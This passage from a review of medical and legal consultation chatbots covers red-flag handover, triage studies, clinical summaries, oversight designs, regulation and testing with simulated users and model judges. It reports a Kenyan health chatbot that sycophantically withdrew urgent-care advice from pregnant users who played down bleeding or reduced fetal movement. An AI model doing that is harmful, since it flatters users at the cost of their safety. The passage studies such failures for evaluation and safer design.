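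Its simulated clients know the answers to the questions that matter and normally give them at once. A real tenant may have lost the notice, so the modest gain from asking would probably be smaller in practice unless the system also helped people find their documents. DLawBench's clients are more difficult, and human reviewers identified their four styles with 97% accuracy. This shows that the styles are distinct, but not that real anxious or distrustful clients behave this way. Real people also change during a conversation, for example by opening up once they feel safe.

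LexPilot covers only Chinese civil law, and Zhang, Li and colleagues warn that its findings may not apply to criminal cases or to common-law countries, where earlier court decisions carry more weight. DLawBench offers a partial check because it includes both Chinese and American law. GPT-5.5 scored 0.612 for legal reasoning on the Chinese cases and 0.512 on the American ones, and 24 of the 26 models did better on the Chinese cases. The American cases contain more facts on average and include many from the Supreme Court, so the gap doesn't show that models know Chinese law better.

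Results for one subject are an even less reliable guide to how well a model will handle the same kind of dispute in another country. GPT-5.5 scored higher on Chinese contract cases (0.589) than on American ones (0.379), but lower on Chinese cases about torts (wrongs such as negligence) and personal rights (0.568) than on American tort cases (0.720).

The general weaknesses seem more likely to apply across jurisdictions. In both countries' cases, models covered more facts than they treated correctly and skipped many of the questions experts wanted them to ask. In *InfoGatherer*'s tests with American bar-exam questions, a model left to decide when to stop asking also stopped too soon. The evidence on eviction is thin, though. DLawBench's American cases come from federal courts, while state courts hear most evictions. The Missouri study tested who qualifies for help, so it doesn't show whether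 a chatbot can establish a tenant's defences under local law.

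## Handing over to a doctor, a lawyer or an emergency service

Someone having a heart attack needs an ambulance before the interview is over, so the system has to be able to hand over at any point in the conversation. Putting the red-flag items first on the checklist is not enough, because a danger sign can also come up later. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, includes a vague complaint whose urgency depends on the next message. If the person then reports weakness on one side of the body, a possible sign of a stroke, they need emergency care, but if they report only a skipped meal and a quick recovery, brief self-care advice may be enough.

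### A check on every message

The system therefore needs a red-flag check that runs on every message, separately from the checklist. Before the chatbot replies, a program compares the new message and the stored record with a list of danger signs. The list has to cover more than the current complaint, since a woman asking about her diet may mention that she is pregnant and bleeding. The program has to check the record too, because answers that seem harmless on their own can be alarming in combination, such as sweating in turn 2 and an aching jaw in turn 9. Fixed rules catch the obvious cases, and a language model can look for the same signs in unusual wording. A warning from either should be enough to trigger a handover.

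The check should then trigger four actions:

1. The program suspends the checklist. The reply gives the warning, the reason for it and the number to call or place to go.
2. The program writes the concern into the record and alerts a member of staff, if the service has any.
3. The conversation stays open, so the person can say that they have no transport or that the pain is getting worse.
4. The concern stays open too, until a professional closes it.

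In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots that people in South Africa, Kenya and India use on WhatsApp. The Kenyan one coaches women with diabetes, some of them pregnant. In one test, it correctly raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, but the program then closed the session because the user had said thanks. In another, it referred a user to a clinician, which ended the session and brought back the main menu. The user's next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person.

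These faults were in the program around the model, so changing the model's instructions didn't fix them. The developers changed the program so that it could not close a session with an unresolved concern, and so that a referral put the user in a queue for a human operator. They also found that the program's emergency rule listed no signs specific to pregnancy, although the model's instructions did. In a transcript, such faults look exactly like bad judgement by the model.

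In a legal consultation, the emergency is usually a deadline. A tenant may have a hearing tomorrow or a reply due on Friday. The program should take the date from the court papers and recalculate the time left whenever the tenant returns, since a routine case can become urgent within days. Once the deadline is close, the program should skip the remaining questions, show the deadline, and send the information it has gathered to an office that can act in time. It needs a list of opening hours to do this, because a law centre that is closed until after the hearing cannot help. It should also tell the tenant that the hearing will probably go ahead even if no lawyer has called back.

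### When people play their symptoms down

A chatbot can recognise an emergency and then drop its advice to seek care when the user offers a reassuring explanation. The Kenyan chatbot told a user who was 32 weeks pregnant, and whose baby was moving less, to seek urgent care. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot answered that this could be normal and no longer advised urgent care. Another user was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding. When she said that the bleeding had stopped and that sex might have caused it, the chatbot replied that this was usually not a problem.

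Sycophancy is especially dangerous when users play down their symptoms and the chatbot agrees with them. People may do this because they are afraid, or because they worry about the price of care or losing a day's pay. Mittal and colleagues point out that satisfaction scores won't reveal the problem, because users tend to rate agreeable replies more highly.

At first, the Kenyan chatbot stuck to its emergency advice in two of the nine scenarios in which the user played down symptoms. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all nine, whether it ran on ChatGPT or on MedGemma, a medical model. The bleeding woman made six arguments in a row, including that she was losing only a tiny amount of blood, that she had no pain and that her partner was at work. The chatbot answered each one and still told her to go to hospital.

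The improvement is encouraging but may not carry over fully to real users, because the developers fixed faults that simulated users had exposed and then tested with simulated users again. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both played the users and graded the conversations. In the early rounds, a fault let the chatbot carry memories from one test into the next, which makes the starting figure less reliable. The South African chatbot also still understated the urgency of a suspected meningitis case. It refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

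A sensible rule is that the chatbot should not lower the level of urgency because the user reassures it. Some of these replies did contain information, such as that the bleeding had stopped, but none that made an examination unnecessary. A professional should decide whether a new fact does.

The check also has to work in the user's language. In the Indian chatbot, which screens people for a course of breathing exercises, MedGemma handled English well. But it consistently missed short qualifying phrases, such as "only for a week", in Hindi and in the mix of Hindi and English that many users type. Those phrases could determine whether a person was eligible.

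### The test of ChatGPT Health

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, more than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT about their health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The tool lets users upload medical records and connect fitness apps. A month later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the first independent test of its safety.

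Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study of AI triage that used 60 written cases from 21 medical specialties. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. The team then made 16 versions of each case by varying the patient's race and gender, adding obstacles such as having no insurance, and, in some versions, having someone play the symptoms down. This produced 960 conversations, each with one message and one reply.

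AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough (under-triage) in 52% of true emergencies and too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases, but did well with cases in between. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the tool sent none of the patients without an emergency to an emergency department, but it told many who could have rested at home to take steps such as booking an appointment.

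ChatGPT Health had little trouble with strokes and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma case, it named early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that in borderline cases, it was much more likely to suggest less urgent care when friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. Its suicide alerts were also unreliable, appearing more consistently for people at lower risk than for people who had described how they would harm themselves.

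OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold that way. The company said it had built the tool for conversations where users ask follow-up questions and add context, and that few people had access to it yet.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an independent analysis of the published data, supported part of this objection. Enrico Coiera, who had criticised Babylon's test eight years earlier, was a co-author. The 52% represents 33 errors in 64 replies to four cases, each presented in 16 versions. Two cases described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The other two described asthma and produced 28 of the errors.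 A doctor who reviewed the asthma cases for the critique did not agree that they clearly needed an emergency department.

The original instructions also made the tool pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Replies rated as less than an emergency |
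|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Ordinary prose | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8% |

In the third row, every reply counted as an error was rated as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the models' advice was typically to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made urgent care depend on information not yet in the conversation, and 37% included a question for the patient.

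The critique shows that 52% is an unreliable estimate of how often such tools miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health reliably recognizes emergencies, because the researchers could not test it: OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They also ran only one version of each case, so they did not test how replies change when relatives play symptoms down. In every format, most replies to the asthma case without measurements recommended less than emergency care.

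Triage advice that depends on a reading is incomplete, because the patient may never take the reading. A chatbot guiding the consultation can ask for the reading and adjust its advice accordingly. If the patient doesn't provide it, the chatbot should treat the uncertainty as a red flag.

A model's stated confidence can't replace a check on whether a case should be handed over. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave 112 written cases to each chatbot. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time, so a rule that handed over only the cases they were unsure about would have caught none of the 23. They stated high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings.

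False alarms also do harm. *CARE-Bench* notes that crowded emergency departments lead to delays and worse outcomes for patients. Developers therefore have to measure missed emergencies and false alarms separately, because a single average can hide a high rate of either.

### What the summary should contain

Most consultations end without an emergency, and the system then writes a summary for the professional. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, asked ten outpatient doctors what they would want to see. The doctors favoured the SOAP note, a standard format with four parts:

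- **Subjective** is what the patient reports, including the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and allergies.
- **Objective** is what somebody has measured or observed, such as blood pressure or a scan.
- **Assessment** is the likely diagnosis and the alternatives.
- **Plan** is what should happen next.

A chatbot can't examine anyone, so the objective part of the note will often contain only readings the patient took at home. The doctors also wanted the full conversation beside the note so they could check the note against it.

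A summary for a lawyer should start with the next deadline, followed by the parties, dates and papers. It should then give the other side's likely version of events and the evidence for each disputed fact. It should keep the client's legal theory separate from the facts, for the same reason that a medical summary should keep the patient's guess at a diagnosis separate.

The user should check the summary before it leaves the system. The Boston version of Google's AMIE and the version Vedadi and colleagues built both read the summary back to the patient. DiagLink, the template-based system mentioned earlier, shows the history in a panel that fills up as the patient talks, and the patient can correct it before submitting. A running display lets people catch a mistake while they still remember what they said. With either design, a tired patient may approve a long page without reading it, so it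 would be safer to ask separately about the two or three entries the advice depends on.

If the chatbot's summary leaves allergies blank, the doctor can't tell whether the patient has none, doesn't know, or was never asked. Each entry should therefore show whether the patient answered, didn't know, or wasn't asked.

| Status | In a chest-pain summary | In an eviction summary |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Mild pain this morning, in the patient's words | Hearing date, from a photograph of the court papers |
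| Unknown | Asked about heart disease in the family; patient does not know | Asked when the tenancy began; tenant does not remember |
| Declined | Asked about smoking; patient preferred not to answer | Asked who lives in the home; tenant preferred not to answer |
| Contradictory | "No medicines" in turn 3, a daily tablet in turn 8 | Notice came on the 3rd, but the postmark is from the 5th |
| Not asked | Interview ended before this item | Interview ended before this item |

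When two pieces of information contradict each other, the summary should show both and where each came from. If the system silently keeps only the later one, the professional gets no warning that something is wrong. In DiagLink, Zhou and colleagues similarly label each piece of information with its source, so a doctor can tell a patient's own report from an inference by the model.

A chatbot should hand a case over to a professional when it can't get certain information. If someone's chest pain or medicines are still unclear after one to three follow-up questions, the Indian chatbot's rules require it to refer them to a clinician instead of enrolling them in the exercises. Wrong enrolments fell from four to none over two rounds of testing.

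### How a summary can mislead

Language models sometimes add details nobody mentioned or omit ones that came up. Vedadi and colleagues found such errors at a rate of 12.5% for AMIE, compared with 21% for doctors and 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants doing the same task. It was generally hard to tell whether these errors would have changed the diagnosis or treatment. In one case, though, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen. It then used the supposed absence of pain there to argue against an inflamed gallbladder, which would have seemed sound to a doctor who read only the note.

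An early diagnosis can do more lasting damage than a wrong detail. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted AI-written notes into older hospital records and had language models summarise the result. The summaries repeated diagnoses that the notes had offered only as possibilities and that the record did not support. Standard quality measures did not detect them. A clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries found ten such diagnoses, all still described as "possible". Because the notes were created for the experiment, it can't show how often this happens in hospitals, but it does show how a chatbot's guess could reach a doctor who never saw the original conversation.

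Doctors may not catch these errors, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) divides its effects into two kinds: a person can miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or adopt a wrong suggestion without checking it. The risk is greatest when the person is short of time and the system seems authoritative, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). Both conditions apply to a busy doctor reading a well-written note.

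One precaution against anchoring is to show the doctor the facts first and hide the suggested diagnoses until the doctor has written down an opinion. Zhou and colleagues tested this in DiagLink with 12 doctors and 12 acted cases. Doctors who saw the suggestions at once put the right diagnosis first in nine cases and took 7.8 minutes on average. Those who saw them only after giving their own opinion got ten right and took 9.8 minutes. They conclude that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect, but a test with 12 cases could detect only a very large one. The extra two minutes seem justified when a mistake would be serious.

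### Who gives the advice

Existing systems differ mainly in who advises the patient. Guardrailed AMIE and DiagLink collect the facts and leave the advice to a doctor. Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, gives advice itself, and a doctor reviews each message soon afterwards. ChatGPT Health gives advice with no doctor involved.

| | Doctor advises | System advises, doctor reviews | System advises alone |
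|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Guardrailed AMIE, DiagLink | Mo | ChatGPT Health |
| Advice reaches the patient | After a doctor approves it | At once | At once |
| Doctor's work | Reads and edits a note | Reads every message, then contacts the patient | None |
| Evidence | 60 and 12 acted cases | 298 real conversations | 60 written cases |
| Main cost | The patient waits | A doctor must be on duty | Nobody corrects a mistake |

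**The doctor advises.** Guardrailed AMIE may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment for the individual patient. A second model checks every reply before it is sent and rewrites any that contain such advice, up to three times, because an instruction alone might fail when a worried patient asks "could it be cancer?" AMIE then drafts a SOAP note and a message to the patient. A doctor can edit both, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

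Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 cases. AMIE, 20 doctors with a few years' experience, and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed these patients under the same restrictions. AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, compared with 40.0% for the doctors and 51.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Its first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the other group. The supervising doctors sent AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of cases.

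The comparison puts the human groups at a disadvantage because they had no training in interviewing by text without giving advice. Doctors learn to explain their thinking while they take a history. Examiners also don't expect a good clinician to ask about every warning sign on the list.

Supervising AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but it was tiring because AMIE's notes were long. Independent raters judged that the doctors' edits did not improve AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. A common edit was to add a more urgent level of care, which matters for safety because AMIE's plans sometimes did not mention that a patient might need hospital treatment. Several supervisors wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

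Any chatbot that copies this design needs an exception for emergencies. The design's definition of forbidden advice includes personal referrals, so a strict check could delete a sentence telling someone to go to hospital. DiagGPT's instruction never to suggest a medical expert has the same flaw.

DiagLink hides its suggested diagnoses from the patient, and the doctor decides when to discuss them. The doctor can also reopen the chat to ask for more information. The doctor takes responsibility for the diagnosis by signing the report, and the system records every change and when it was made. In Zhou and colleagues' study, doctors took 7.8 minutes per case with DiagLink and 18.6 minutes when they interviewed the patient themselves by text, with a language model to consult. They ranked the right diagnosis first in nine of 12 cases with DiagLink and seven without it. Much of the time saved was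 probably the interview, which the patient still had to complete with DiagLink. The people playing patients nevertheless felt more relaxed with DiagLink, rating this 4.58 out of 5, compared with 2.33 without it.

Google's study with real patients in Boston used a looser arrangement. AMIE itself presented possible diagnoses while a doctor watched live, and the patient's own clinician received these diagnoses before the appointment.

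**The system advises and a doctor reviews.** *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chatbot Mo worked in Alan's existing chat service. A general practitioner had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, and could hide a message or take over the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor read the whole conversation and wrote to the patient.

Over three weeks in autumn 2024, people started 1,566 conversations while Mo was active. The system excluded 41% of them, including administrative questions and any with signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to a random half of the rest, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. The doctors rated 95% of the conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, though one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. They hid three of Mo's 1,265 messages. Patients who had been offered Mo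 rated their satisfaction at 4.58 out of 5, against 4.42 for those who had only a doctor, and both groups trusted the information about equally.

The main attraction is speed, as the typical wait for a reply fell from 4.8 minutes to 0.2. But a patient can read a bad message, and act on it, before the doctor hides it. A review after 15 minutes is much too late for someone having a heart attack, so this arrangement needs an automatic red-flag check as much as the others do. Lizée and colleagues don't report whether Mo saved the doctors any time, and a doctor who reads every message and then writes to the patient may save little.

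The results also cover only existing users of the service, mostly young adults, with an average age of about 32. Patients rated only a fifth of the eligible conversations. The doctors who graded Mo worked for the service that ran it, and three weeks is too short to reveal rare accidents.

**The system advises alone.** This arrangement is the cheapest and is available at any hour, including to people who have no doctor. Its main danger is seen in the urgent cases, but it also creates work for doctors later. In *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy, the ChatGPT Health study's lead author, describes a patient who was due for surgery on large bladder stones and a blocked prostate. The patient had used AI to research a different procedure, which would have left some of the problems untreated, and wanted to discuss it. Ramaswamy considers many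 such questions reasonable, but he now has to anticipate them. If the chatbot sent its conversation to the doctor, the doctor could at least see where the idea came from.

Legal chatbots also differ in whether they leave the advice to a professional. The Missouri eligibility tool collected facts and left the advice to legal-aid staff, while the Chinese assistant that offered multiple-choice questions gave its own legal analysis. A lawyer who reviews advice afterwards often has more time than a doctor, but not when a reply is due the next day.

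### What the law requires

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. It does not exempt software that advises patients, so a system that suggests diagnoses to the public may be subject to rules that don't apply to one that suggests them to doctors. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care.

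American states generally reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers. General information about eviction is allowed, but advice on one tenant's case may count as unauthorised practice, and the boundary varies between states. DoNotPay marketed its service as a "robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's. The commission's final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers. It also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

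In the European Union, each member state has its own rules on who may give legal advice. For software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment, EU law generally requires an outside body to assess it before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk and requires human oversight, although these duties do not begin before August 2027. As *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* points out, the Act leaves open how to divide responsibility when a doctor and an AI system reach a harmful decision together. A service therefore has to settle in advance, and in writing, who is responsible for a case between the chatbot's last message and when a professional opens the file.

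## Testing with simulated patients and clients

A clinic or legal-aid office can use simulated users to find many of a consultation system's faults before any patient or client uses it. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) estimate that 10,000 test conversations take two to three days of computing and about 15 hours of expert review. They estimate more than 1,100 hours of work if people play the patients and experts grade every conversation.

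### The parts of a test

A test needs a case, a simulated user, a turn limit and a judge. The case is a full record of one person's problem, including the right result and the facts the system has to discover. The simulated user has instructions about which facts to volunteer, which to give only when asked, and which to treat as unknown. The turn limit ends conversations that are not reaching a result. The judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, compares the conversation and its result with the case record.

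For the eviction checklist, the instructions for one simulated tenant might read:

- **Opening message:** "My landlord is taking me to court over the rent. What can I do?"
- **Give when asked:** the address, the papers and their dates, the sum claimed.
- **Give only if asked about repairs:** the heating failed in January, and you reported it by text message.
- **You don't know:** when the tenancy began.
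- **Your own question, after the system's third:** "Can he keep my deposit?"

A case is unfair if even a good interviewer could not find the hidden fact. For DLawBench, the legal test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues had a second legal expert check that the conversation could reveal the client's mistaken beliefs. They also ran an automatic check for court language in the client's account, since a client who used the wording of a judgment would reveal the answer.

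The simulated user also needs a rule for questions that the record doesn't cover. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its simulated patient to treat missing information as unknown, not as a "no". The simulated patient may fill in a small detail only if it would be absurd for a patient not to know it.

### Measures from weakest to strongest

| Measure | What it counts | How a poor system can still score well |
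|---|---|---|
| Rounds used | Exchanges before the result | It stops too early |
| Items completed | Checklist items settled | It skips the item that decides the case |
| Facts covered | Share of the case's facts brought out | It collects facts that don't matter |
| Sufficiency | Cases in which the facts gathered settle the answer | It draws the wrong conclusion from them |
| Correct result | Cases with the right advice or referral | It guesses |
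| Missed red flags | Emergencies and close deadlines it failed to act on | It treats everyone as an emergency |

Suppose the tenant above has received both a notice and court papers, so all ten items on the eviction checklist apply. The system settles nine of them but never asks about disrepair, which is item 9, so completion is 90%. The tenant agrees that a month's rent is unpaid, and the landlord's papers are in order. However, local law lets tenants deduct the cost of serious disrepair from the rent, so the tenant may have a defence if the heating is broken but will probably lose otherwise. The nine answers are the same in either case, so sufficiency is zero.

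Suppose the office runs the test with ten simulated tenants like this one, three of whom have serious disrepair. If a system skips item 9 and tells all ten that they will probably lose, it scores 90% for completion, 0% for sufficiency and 70% for correct results. The seven correct results are luck, and tenants like the other three may give up a home they could have kept. An office should therefore report correct results together with sufficiency.

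The number of rounds in a consultation is an especially poor guide to a model's accuracy. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning on 214 simulated patients. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate (46.7% against 35.5%) and used fewer rounds (7.3 against 9.7). Llama-3.3-70B also became more accurate with reasoning, but it still used 10 rounds.

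Fact coverage can also be a misleading measure, because a few decisive facts can be more useful than a long list. In MedRoundsQA, which turns exam cases into interviews, Mohamed and colleagues found that the most accurate interviewer, Kimi-K2.5, elicited only 14% of the recorded facts and was right in 42% of cases. HuatuoGPT elicited 37% of the facts but was right in only 36% of cases.

Sufficiency is harder to measure. MT-InfoSeek could calculate it because its problems have a known set of necessary facts, which most consultations lack. Johri and colleagues used a method that any office could copy. They had doctors read finished interviews and judge whether each pointed to a single most likely diagnosis, regardless of the model's conclusion. GPT-4's interviews did so in 53% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 31%.

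A correct result does not show how the system reached it. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, found that models with similar diagnostic accuracy differed substantially in efficiency and in the quality of their questions. Missed red flags should count most because a single one can lead to a death or the loss of a home.

### CRAFT-MD

Johri and colleagues built CRAFT-MD, a test that measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to interview a patient instead of reading a finished case description. They used 2,000 written cases from 12 medical specialties. One model played the patient and answered in everyday language, the model under test asked questions until it made a diagnosis, and a third model compared that diagnosis with the correct one. Dermatologists checked 180 of the conversations.

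Each case appeared in four forms, with and without a choice of four answers. These are GPT-4's results:

| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| The finished case description | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| An interview with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's first message | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Its own interview, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

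GPT-4 scored 19 points lower with answer options and 22 points lower without them when it had to interview the patient. Rewriting the interview as a paragraph recovered only about four points with options and less than one without, so having the facts scattered through a conversation explains a small part of the loss. Most of the loss probably came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained. The doctors judged that it had taken a complete relevant history in 71% of the interviews they read.

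GPT-3.5 and two small open models also did worse in interviews. The scores without answer options are somewhat too low, because some of the public cases had several possible diagnoses once the options were removed.

These models are now old, but later work has found the same drop. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* independently applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board questions and found lower accuracy in conversation. In Mohamed and colleagues' test from September 2026, Kimi-K2.5 fell from 72% with the full record to 42% in an interview, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64% to 25%.

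Mohamed and colleagues also had three resident physicians interview the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. The residents were right in only 48% of cases, but five models averaged 27%. The residents also needed fewer turns, 7.3 on average compared with 12.3 for the models, so better interviewing was possible.

The team reviewed 943 of the models' failures. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that mattered, and in 40% it hedged instead of naming a diagnosis. Hedging counts as failure in this test, but in a real consultation "it could be either, so see a doctor today" may be good advice. An office that copies this kind of test should count a referral as correct where a professional would have made one.

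TeleMedBench, from November 2026, covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max. A consultation passes only if the clinical decisions, the conversation and the use of software tools are all good enough. The best model passed 23.4% of 579 cases. A failed software command or a badly structured note was enough to fail a consultation, so the ones that failed didn't necessarily include bad medical advice. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions but often failed on tool use. TeleMedBench doesn't repeat CRAFT-MD's comparison with a finished description.

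### Making simulated users harder

Simulated users usually make a system look better than real users would, because they cooperate, answer precisely and never misremember. DiagGPT instructed its simulated user to follow the system's guidance. In CRAFT-MD, the simulated patient answered accurately more than 99.9% of the time when the case record covered the question, which is better recall than any real patient has.

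Newer tests make the user harder to interview in several ways:

- **Vagueness.** *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a simulated patient that reports symptoms less specifically.
- **Unclear communication.** In *VeriSim* (2026), which adds such difficulties on purpose, the scores of three older medical models fell by 16 to 22 points.
- **Background.** Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and changed only how the patient spoke. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most.
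- **Reluctance.** The withdrawn clients in DLawBench are an example from law.
- **Their own questions.** TeleMedBench's patients have an agenda of questions, worries, corrections and pictures to share, and each entry has a condition for when to raise it. They introduce at most one new topic per turn.

An example from Mohamed and colleagues shows how much a patient's wording matters. When a patient with heart failure talked about eating too much salt, the model moved towards stomach complaints. It asked about breathlessness when lying down, which pointed to the right diagnosis, when the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling.

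A simulated patient that asks questions can test whether the chatbot returns to its checklist afterwards. The questions have to come at believable moments, or the test only measures how the chatbot copes with random interruptions. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient for training nurses that tracks the patient's worries and what the patient still doesn't understand. It answers the nurse before asking its own question. If the reply is inadequate, it asks once more and then drops the subject. It also keeps quiet during urgent exchanges. Nursing experts rated the timing of its questions at 4.07 out of 5, but the study didn't compare it with a simpler simulated patient.

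A simulated user can also reveal when a system asks too many questions at once. In CRAFT-MD, incomplete answers typically came after the model had put several questions in one message. A developer can have the simulated user always answer only one question at a time, then check whether the system repeats the unanswered ones.

### How realistic simulated users are

Researchers usually check the realism of simulated patients and clients by asking people to rate conversations. VeriSim's patients scored 4.05 out of 5. In *Think Like a Doctor*, three physicians compared 41 pairs of replies and preferred the vaguer patient's reply in 46.3% of pairs and the original patient's in 24.4%. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) found that a detailed psychological profile made simulated psychiatric patients more lifelike and less likely to disclose too much, but its 30 pairs of cases did not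 establish that they were equivalent to real patients. Kurtz (2026) used a stricter test in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, asking raters to tell a model's replies from real ones. The conversations used for comparison are often artificial too. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses conversations with human actors because privacy rules make real ones hard to obtain.

Simulated patients can each be believable but too much alike as a group, a serious fault that ratings of single conversations can miss. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested for this by having 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and comparing their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A person can score 18 by rating six symptoms at 3 and the rest at 0, or by rating all nine at 2. Real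 people reach the same total in many ways, but the models usually gave nearly every symptom a middling score.

Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people. Real people with high PHQ-9 totals answered "not at all" to 10 to 15% of the questions, while simulated patients with high totals did so for less than 5%. Even students asked to fake the effects of an injury were more realistic in this respect than the simulated patients.

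This uniformity can make a useless system look good. *The Average Patient* tests a system that interviews patients and records which symptoms they have. When the simulated patients had real people's symptom profiles, the system got 96 to 98% of the symptoms right, while one that reported every symptom as present would have got 81%. When the patients were given only the severity of their depression, they had almost every symptom, so the test could not distinguish the two systems.

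If every simulated heart patient reports sweating, breathlessness and arm pain, the test can't show whether the system would recognise a heart patient whose only symptom is an aching jaw.

Asking the models to vary their patients helped only a little. Giving each simulated patient a real person's symptom profile worked better, restoring half to two-thirds of the natural variation in interviews. A clinic or law office can do the same by building its cases from its own closed files, with identifying details removed. The evidence comes from psychiatric questionnaires, so it doesn't show how uniform simulated tenants or heart patients are.

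The choice of model to play the user may also matter. When Mohamed and colleagues changed the model playing the patient, GPT-4o's accuracy as the doctor changed by no more than two points. But *CLIMB* (2026) notes that in an earlier test, AgentClinic, the doctor's accuracy depended on which model played the patient. The direct way to check whether simulated users are realistic is to have both simulated and real users consult the same system. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in the Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which the next section covers.

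### Faults of model judges

A program can count rounds and check whether the system sent an emergency warning, but in large tests a language model usually judges whether the advice was right.

Model judges differ in how strict they are. Cai and colleagues had four models rate a simulated patient in the same 40 conversations. For overall quality, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an average of 3.2 out of 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 4.4, while the nursing experts gave 4.0. With a pass mark of 4, the simulated patient would have failed under Claude and passed under Gemini. Yet Claude's ranking of the conversations was the closest to the experts', with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for Gemini. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing two versions of a system even when its scores mean little on their own.

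The choice of judge can also change the apparent size of an improvement. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the gap between two models was 0.270 when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them and 0.165 when another rater did.

A judge model may also give higher scores to answers from its own maker's models. In Cai and colleagues' study, an OpenAI model generated the patient's replies, and the OpenAI judge gave the highest scores on four of the six criteria, though not for overall quality. The study had only 40 conversations and one OpenAI judge, so these scores could reflect either favouritism or general leniency.

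DLawBench uses three models from different companies to judge consultations, but excludes a judge when a model from the same company is playing the lawyer. The final score is the median of three judges' scores or the average of two. On 422 checklist points, the panel agreed with legal experts 95.5% of the time. Because of the exclusions, different panels judge models from different companies. If an excluded judge is unusually strict, models from its company may score higher as a result.

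Comparing a judge with experts is fair only on conversations that were not used to adjust the judge's instructions. Mohamed and colleagues refined their judge on 100 conversations, then left its instructions unchanged and tested it on 200 new ones. It agreed with the majority of three doctors on about 88 to 90% of diagnoses. This agreement is high enough to detect the large drops in their study, but too low to rank two systems that are two points apart.

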